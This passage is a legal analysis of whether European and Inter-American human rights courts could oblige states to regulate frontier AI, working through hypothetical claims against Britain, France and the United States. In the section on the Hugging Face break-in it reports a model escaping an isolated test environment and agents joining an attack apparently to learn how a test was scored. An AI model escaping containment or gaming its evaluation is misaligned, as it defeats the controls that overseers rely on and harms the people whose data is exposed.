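He is right that counting obeyed orders misses some of the African Court's influence. Kenya, Lesotho and South Africa do not let individuals sue them there, but the court's reasoning has reached people in those countries through national judgments. Still, a handful of such judgments in twelve years is a thin record, so his argument works better as advice to judges and lawyers than as a description of what they already do.

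Influence of this kind also depends on how a judgment is written. Viljoen expects general principles to come from clear reasoning and specific orders, and thinks judgments tied closely to one country's facts are less useful elsewhere. A judge in another country could more easily apply a ruling that police may not use facial recognition without a law limiting whom they can search for than a ruling that one city's system was disproportionate on the evidence about that system. *Glukhin* has elements of both. Russia has done nothing about the judgment, but the Council of Europe already presents the judgment's list of safeguards to other governments as a general standard.

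## Whether these duties would reach frontier AI

The European and Inter-American rulings on prevention deal with waste, emissions and other dangers that scientists can measure. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, raises a different kind of fear. People could lose control of a model or misuse it, with deaths on a vast scale as a result. Nobody appears to have asked a regional court whether a state must guard against such a disaster, but the existing law is detailed enough to work out how a claim would probably go.

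### The right to life and an uncertain catastrophe

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, make the fullest argument for such a duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Human rights treaties place no direct duties on companies, so the argument relies on the state's positive obligation to protect life, which applies whether a ministry or a company builds the model.

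The duty can cover threats that no person causes. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court held Russia responsible for failing to protect a town from a mudslide, so a model that had escaped human control could also trigger the duty. The threat does not have to be imminent either. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in 2019 that states must act against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The Committee also endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues extend that approach to AI. They argue that because experts cannot rule out human extinction, which would be irreversible, governments must not wait for certainty before assessing the risk and passing laws on licensing, operating and supervising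 dangerous systems.

They also discuss a stronger rule, under which no company could release a model until it had shown the model to be safe. They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support.

The argument is weakest in moving from environmental hazards to AI. Mudslides had hit the town in *Budayeva* for decades, and officials had left a damaged dam unrepaired despite warnings, so nobody doubted that the hazard existed. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered what rising seas might do to Torres Strait Islanders in ten to fifteen years. But it found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government that had started to study AI risks would also argue that it still had time to protect people.

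Other writers, such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, reject precaution itself. He argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so regulation of those risks should wait until regulators know more. The right to life can also support his position, since a rule that delayed a good diagnostic model could lead to deaths. Druzin and colleagues answer that precaution calls for cost-effective measures, and that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Their argument is a persuasive reason for governments to investigate the risk and regulate its sources, but a much less persuasive reason to presume that a given model is dangerous.

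On 7 September 2026, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the UN Human Rights Council that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (transcript in UNOG Newsroom, *HRC63*, 2026). He asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines and independent verification.

A week later he published an open letter. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), he wrote that the few states hosting the leading companies have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and hold them accountable. He wanted those states to require incident reports and human rights due diligence, and to verify what the systems can do. IPS's *Todos los derechos humanos están en riesgo* (2026) adds that the experts who verify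 the systems should have access to the models, their documentation and their test environments.

None of this binds a state. But the European Court quoted an earlier recommendation from the same UN office in *Glukhin*, and it could quote this letter too. A legal study that Türk's office published in June 2026 would give the judges more support. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), the study sets out states' existing obligations throughout the life of an AI system and centres on human rights due diligence.

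### A claim against the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, has its headquarters in London, and Britain is a party to the European Convention. Suppose a woman in Leeds complains that the state has breached her rights to life (Article 2) and private life (Article 8) by having no binding rules on dangerous AI. The British laws and official statements in this example are real.

She would have to start in the British courts. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to breach Convention rights, but it expressly excludes a failure to put legislation before Parliament. She could still seek judicial review of a ministerial decision, such as relying on voluntary testing, but she would probably lose. In 2021 the High Court refused permission for a similar challenge to climate policy by the campaign group Plan B Earth. Losing would not harm her case at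 Strasbourg, but the court there might reject it if she had not tried the British courts first, as happened to the young Portuguese applicants' complaint against Portugal in *Duarte Agostinho*. If she appealed as far as she could and applied to Strasbourg within four months of the final decision, her case should not fail on this ground.

An applicant in Britain would very probably fail to establish victim status, because an AI disaster would threaten her no more than anyone else in the country, and the European Court of Human Rights rejects complaints made on behalf of the public at large. In *Balmer-Schafroth*, people who lived near a Swiss nuclear power station could point to a particular plant, but they still failed to show a danger that was specific and imminent enough.

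An association would do no better as the law stands, because in the Italian waste case the Court confined its special rule for associations to climate change. A lawyer could argue that AI is likewise a common concern of humankind that burdens future generations, and could quote Türk's remark that the generation now entering adulthood has no say in these decisions. But governments have recognised climate change as a common concern in a treaty and have not done so for AI. The judges also refused to extend the rule to polluted land where people were already ill, so they would probably not extend it to a danger that experts dispute.

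A better applicant would be someone a particular failure would hurt first. In his letter, Türk listed whole populations losing drinking water, heating and financial services among the dangers. Suppose a man in Hull depends on a dialysis machine at home, and a regulator has warned that his water company could not withstand an attack by AI agents. His position would resemble that of the two residents in *Hardy and Maile*, who lived near gas terminals and whose complaint the Court examined on its merits. He would have to drop the argument about extinction but could still make most of the one about regulation.

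A sick claimant living in Britain would have little difficulty with jurisdiction, but it would limit what he could demand. Britain can regulate a laboratory in London and models sold in Hull, but not what a company does in San Francisco or Hangzhou. A man in Dublin with the same illness could not bring the claim against Britain. He would fare better under the Inter-American rule, which bases jurisdiction on who controls the dangerous activity.

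He would have unusually good evidence of what the state knew, and no British government could now plausibly plead ignorance. On 29 November 2026 the leaders of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. The next day Burnham read part of the letter to a committee of MPs, including a passage on companies using AI to build their next models, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he also told the MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point".

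But knowing that nobody can guarantee safety is different from knowing of a real and immediate risk to life. The letter itself calls it "highly uncertain" how far AI will go in building AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told UN News (2026) that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable. In September, several members of the UN's scientific panel on AI warned against apocalyptic rhetoric (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). One of them, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, so judges might discount her view, but the government would cite it. The risk of extinction would probably not count as real and immediate, because the danger itself is in dispute, but the risk of an attack on a water company might, because AI agents have already broken into a real company's systems.

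On causation, the applicant would need to show only that binding rules had a real prospect of reducing the danger. Suppose five companies worldwide each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, for a combined chance of about 4.9%. If British rules halved one company's chance, the total would fall to about 4.4%. These figures are invented, but a cut of a tenth is far more than Switzerland could achieve against global warming. The government would reply that Google could move its riskiest work to California, leaving the danger unchanged. The Court might not accept this prediction as an excuse. In the Swiss case, however, it could rely on treaties that gave each country a share of the work, and no treaty does this for AI.

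The government's main defence would be its margin of appreciation, and it has done quite a lot. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and that up to £15 million would go to research on keeping advanced AI controllable (debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems*, 2026). Under *Öneryıldız*, however, a state must have rules on licensing, operating and supervising a dangerous activity, and testing by agreement with the companies is not such a rule. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators deal with some aspect of AI and none is dedicated to it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, described the law as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

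The government could also argue that Britain is not far behind other countries. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, as saying that no country has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. But 27 of the 46 Convention states apply the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a similar comparison counted against Britain in *S. and Marper*. The margin of appreciation also protects the choices a state makes, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. The man in Hull would therefore have a fair chance of showing that Britain needed some binding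 rules, but very little chance of showing that it needed any particular ones.

If he won, the Court would declare a violation and leave the remedy to Britain. It would not order Google DeepMind to stop training a model. Parliament could start from the joint committee's 20 recommendations, which include due diligence duties on AI developers and on the organisations that use their systems (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British bill, so a judgment could substantially affect the bill's timing.

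### A claim about the Hugging Face break-in

Harm that has already happened is a simpler case. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

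Suppose the agents copied the private files, home address and messages of a software developer in Lyon. Her claim under Article 8 would depend on that exposure, because the Court might consider the harm too slight if only her email address had leaked.

Neither OpenAI nor the United States can be a defendant at Strasbourg, so someone in France would have to complain that France had failed to protect her privacy from a private company. The nearest precedent is *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). Someone had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the person. The European Court held that Finland had violated Article 8 because its law left the boy without practical protection.

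She would easily meet the victim requirement if Hugging Face told her that the agents had taken her files. If it did not, the evidence would be in the logs from the OpenAI test. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her medical records, but the hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations. The Finnish courts rejected her claim for lack of proof. The European Court found a violation because the hospital's poor record-keeping had made proof impossible. That hospital and its records were publicly owned, but the OpenAI test logs belong to an American company that France may be unable to compel to hand them over.

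France would have strong defences on the remaining points. The European Union's data protection regulation lets her complain to a regulator and sue for compensation in her own country. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Union's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was adequate. If those remedies worked, she would not need to go to the Strasbourg court. France could also argue that before July 2026 it had no reason to expect an attack from inside an American company's test, and that no French rule would have prevented it. She would probably lose against France, even though the harm to her was real.

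Her chances would improve if French judges decided that nobody was liable because no human had chosen the target. The Next Web notes that the law is still unsettled on who is liable when an autonomous system acts on its own. If France left that question unresolved and she got nothing, her case would look much more like *K.U.* She would also have a better claim if France ignored July's warning and the same thing happened to her again.

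The case would be easiest if the test had taken place in London and the victim lived in Britain, because the UK could have supervised the company and would also have owed her the duty.

### Petitioning against the United States

Most frontier developers are American, and the only regional body that can hear a complaint against the United States is the Inter-American Commission. It would apply the American Declaration, which protects life, personal security and private life. A petitioner must first go through the American courts and then normally file within six months of the final decision. The Commission decides whether the petition is admissible and hears both sides before it publishes any recommendations.

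The Commission has gone further than American constitutional law in protecting people from private violence. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales, later Jessica Lenahan, repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to enforce a restraining order after her estranged husband took their three daughters. The police did very little, and the girls were later found shot dead in his truck. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced. In 2011 the Commission found that the United States had violated the Declaration by failing to protect her and her daughters with due diligence. A person harmed by an American company's AI agents could rely on the same duty.

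A petition about AI risk in general would be much less likely to succeed. In 2005 Sheila Watt-Cloutier and 62 other Inuit complained to the Commission that American greenhouse gas emissions were destroying their way of life. The Commission declined to process the petition the following year because it could not determine from the information provided whether there had been a violation, though it held a hearing on the subject in 2007. The Inter-American Court's climate opinion would help a petition like theirs today, but it would not help AI petitioners prove that a future model will endanger anyone in particular.

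The United States generally answers petitions but maintains that the Commission can only make recommendations, and U.S. courts have agreed. In 2001 the Commission found that the death sentence of Juan Raul Garza, a federal prisoner, violated the Declaration. A federal appeals court refused to stop the execution, holding that the Commission's decisions did not bind the United States, and the government executed Garza days later.

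The Commission can also request precautionary measures, its version of interim measures, when a situation is serious, urgent and likely to cause irreparable harm. In December 2020 it requested them for Lisa Montgomery, who had severe mental illness and was on federal death row. The government executed her six weeks later. A request to delay the release of an AI model would be unlikely to do better. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

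American states are a more promising route. The Next Web reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded that evidence of the Hugging Face break-in be preserved. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A judge in that case could issue an order binding OpenAI. A petition to the Commission makes more sense if such lawsuits fail, partly because the Commission's report would document the gap in American law.

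### Whether interim measures are fast enough

Regional courts can act within hours. On 14 June 2022, an order from the European Court in an Iraqi asylum seeker's case led Britain to cancel its first deportation flight to Rwanda that evening. Since *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* (2005), the Court has treated such orders as binding and held that a state that ignores one breaches the Convention.

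An interim order from the Court requires an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right. Suppose a London company plans to release a model on Monday, and a leaked test report shows it can shut down hospital networks. A patient in intensive care could ask the Court to order Britain to stop the release. She would have to show within days that the model put her life at imminent risk, while the company held nearly all the evidence. Deportation cases are simpler because the judges know who will be deported, when and to where.

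The closest precedent for stopping a large project is the Belo Monte dam in the Brazilian Amazon. In April 2011 the Inter-American Commission asked Brazil to suspend the dam's licensing until it had consulted the indigenous communities there. Brazil called the request unjustified and withheld money from the Organization of American States. In July the Commission replaced its request for a suspension with one for measures to protect the communities' health and territory, and Brazil built the dam. A government could react similarly to a request to stop a flagship AI model.

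A smaller order would be more likely to succeed. The European Court can also indicate measures for the proper conduct of its proceedings, so it could ask a government to make sure that a company keeps its logs and a copy of the model. Litigation is slow, and a developer may have replaced the model long before the judges examine it. The Court might also ask for an independent test before release, which would delay the release by weeks instead of preventing it.

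An interim order could not undo the release of a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. An applicant would therefore have to learn of the danger before release, and at present she would usually depend on the company or a whistleblower for that information.

### Arguments for and against these courts

One good reason to use these courts is that they already exist. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for governments to agree on binding limits for AI by the end of 2026. The Next Web found no such agreement a year later, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty is not in force. The human rights treaties have been in force for decades, and judges have applied their general wording to DNA databases and methane. But general wording has limits. British courts have enforced Convention rights since 2000, but the joint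 committee still found that people harmed by AI would be left without redress.

These treaties also let individuals start a case. A resident of any of the 46 European states can apply to the Court without a fee or her government's permission, whereas negotiations on AI take place between governments and companies. Outside Europe, few people can take a case to a regional court themselves. Even in Europe, applicants must be victims, and a danger to everyone may not make any one person a victim. Individual applications would therefore be most useful after smaller accidents, when people can show how they were harmed.

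A ruling can change the law for everyone in the country, and sometimes in other countries. Sweden rewrote its interception rules within three years of losing at the European Court of Human Rights, while Hungary has still not fixed its surveillance law ten years after its own loss there. Compliance with a ruling on AI may fall somewhere between the two. Governments resist limits on their own security services, but a judgment on AI would mostly require them to regulate companies, and some ministers may welcome a reason to do so.

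Delay is the most serious objection. If the man in Hull sued in early 2027 and spent two years in the British courts, and Strasbourg then took its average of 28 months for a priority case, he would have a judgment in mid-2031. The developers would have released many new models by then. His lawyers could reply that a duty to license and inspect would cover later models too, that the Court still relies on *Öneryıldız*, from 2004, and that a pending case puts pressure on a government long before judgment. These are good answers if the danger develops gradually, but not if a disaster happens before the case has any effect.

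The judges would also need to understand the evidence. In her Verfassungsblog essay, Llorens asks how far judges and their legal staff can be expected to understand the architecture of AI systems, and how to train them to assess evidence and claims about bias, opacity and accuracy. In most cases they could ask whether the government had assessed the risk, what its own experts had advised and why it had not followed the advice, without having to decide how a model works. The AI Security Institute's letter would be more useful to them than a technical description of the model. This approach works less well where a state has no competent experts, or where its experts and the company's disagree.

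The absence of the United States and China is a harder problem. A judgment against Britain could reach Google DeepMind but not the main laboratories of OpenAI or Anthropic. European states still have some influence over foreign developers. They can set conditions for selling models in their territory, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Türk addressed the countries in AI's supply chains as well as those that host the developers. A court would probably accept that a state must regulate what is sold within its borders. It would be far less likely to tell the Dutch government whom ASML may supply, because many independent decisions separate a chip-making machine from a disaster.

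Some lawyers would rather these courts stayed out of AI. In the Swiss climate case, Judge Eicke accused his colleagues of inventing rights, and a ruling on AI would invite the same charge while having less scientific agreement to support it. The governments that complained about the Court's migration rulings might point to it as further evidence that the Court had gone too far. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu, whom Druzin and colleagues cite, has a different concern. He wants to end the monopoly of human rights on assessing harm so that lawyers can use a wider range of protections. Product safety law, for instance, can keep a dangerous product off the market before it has hurt anyone.

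The judges could avoid much of the first criticism by ruling on what the government had failed to do. They can check the statute book to see whether Britain has a law that lets an inspector enter a laboratory. They have neither a treaty nor agreed science for deciding how capable a model may safely become, so the criticism would be justified if they tried to rule on that.
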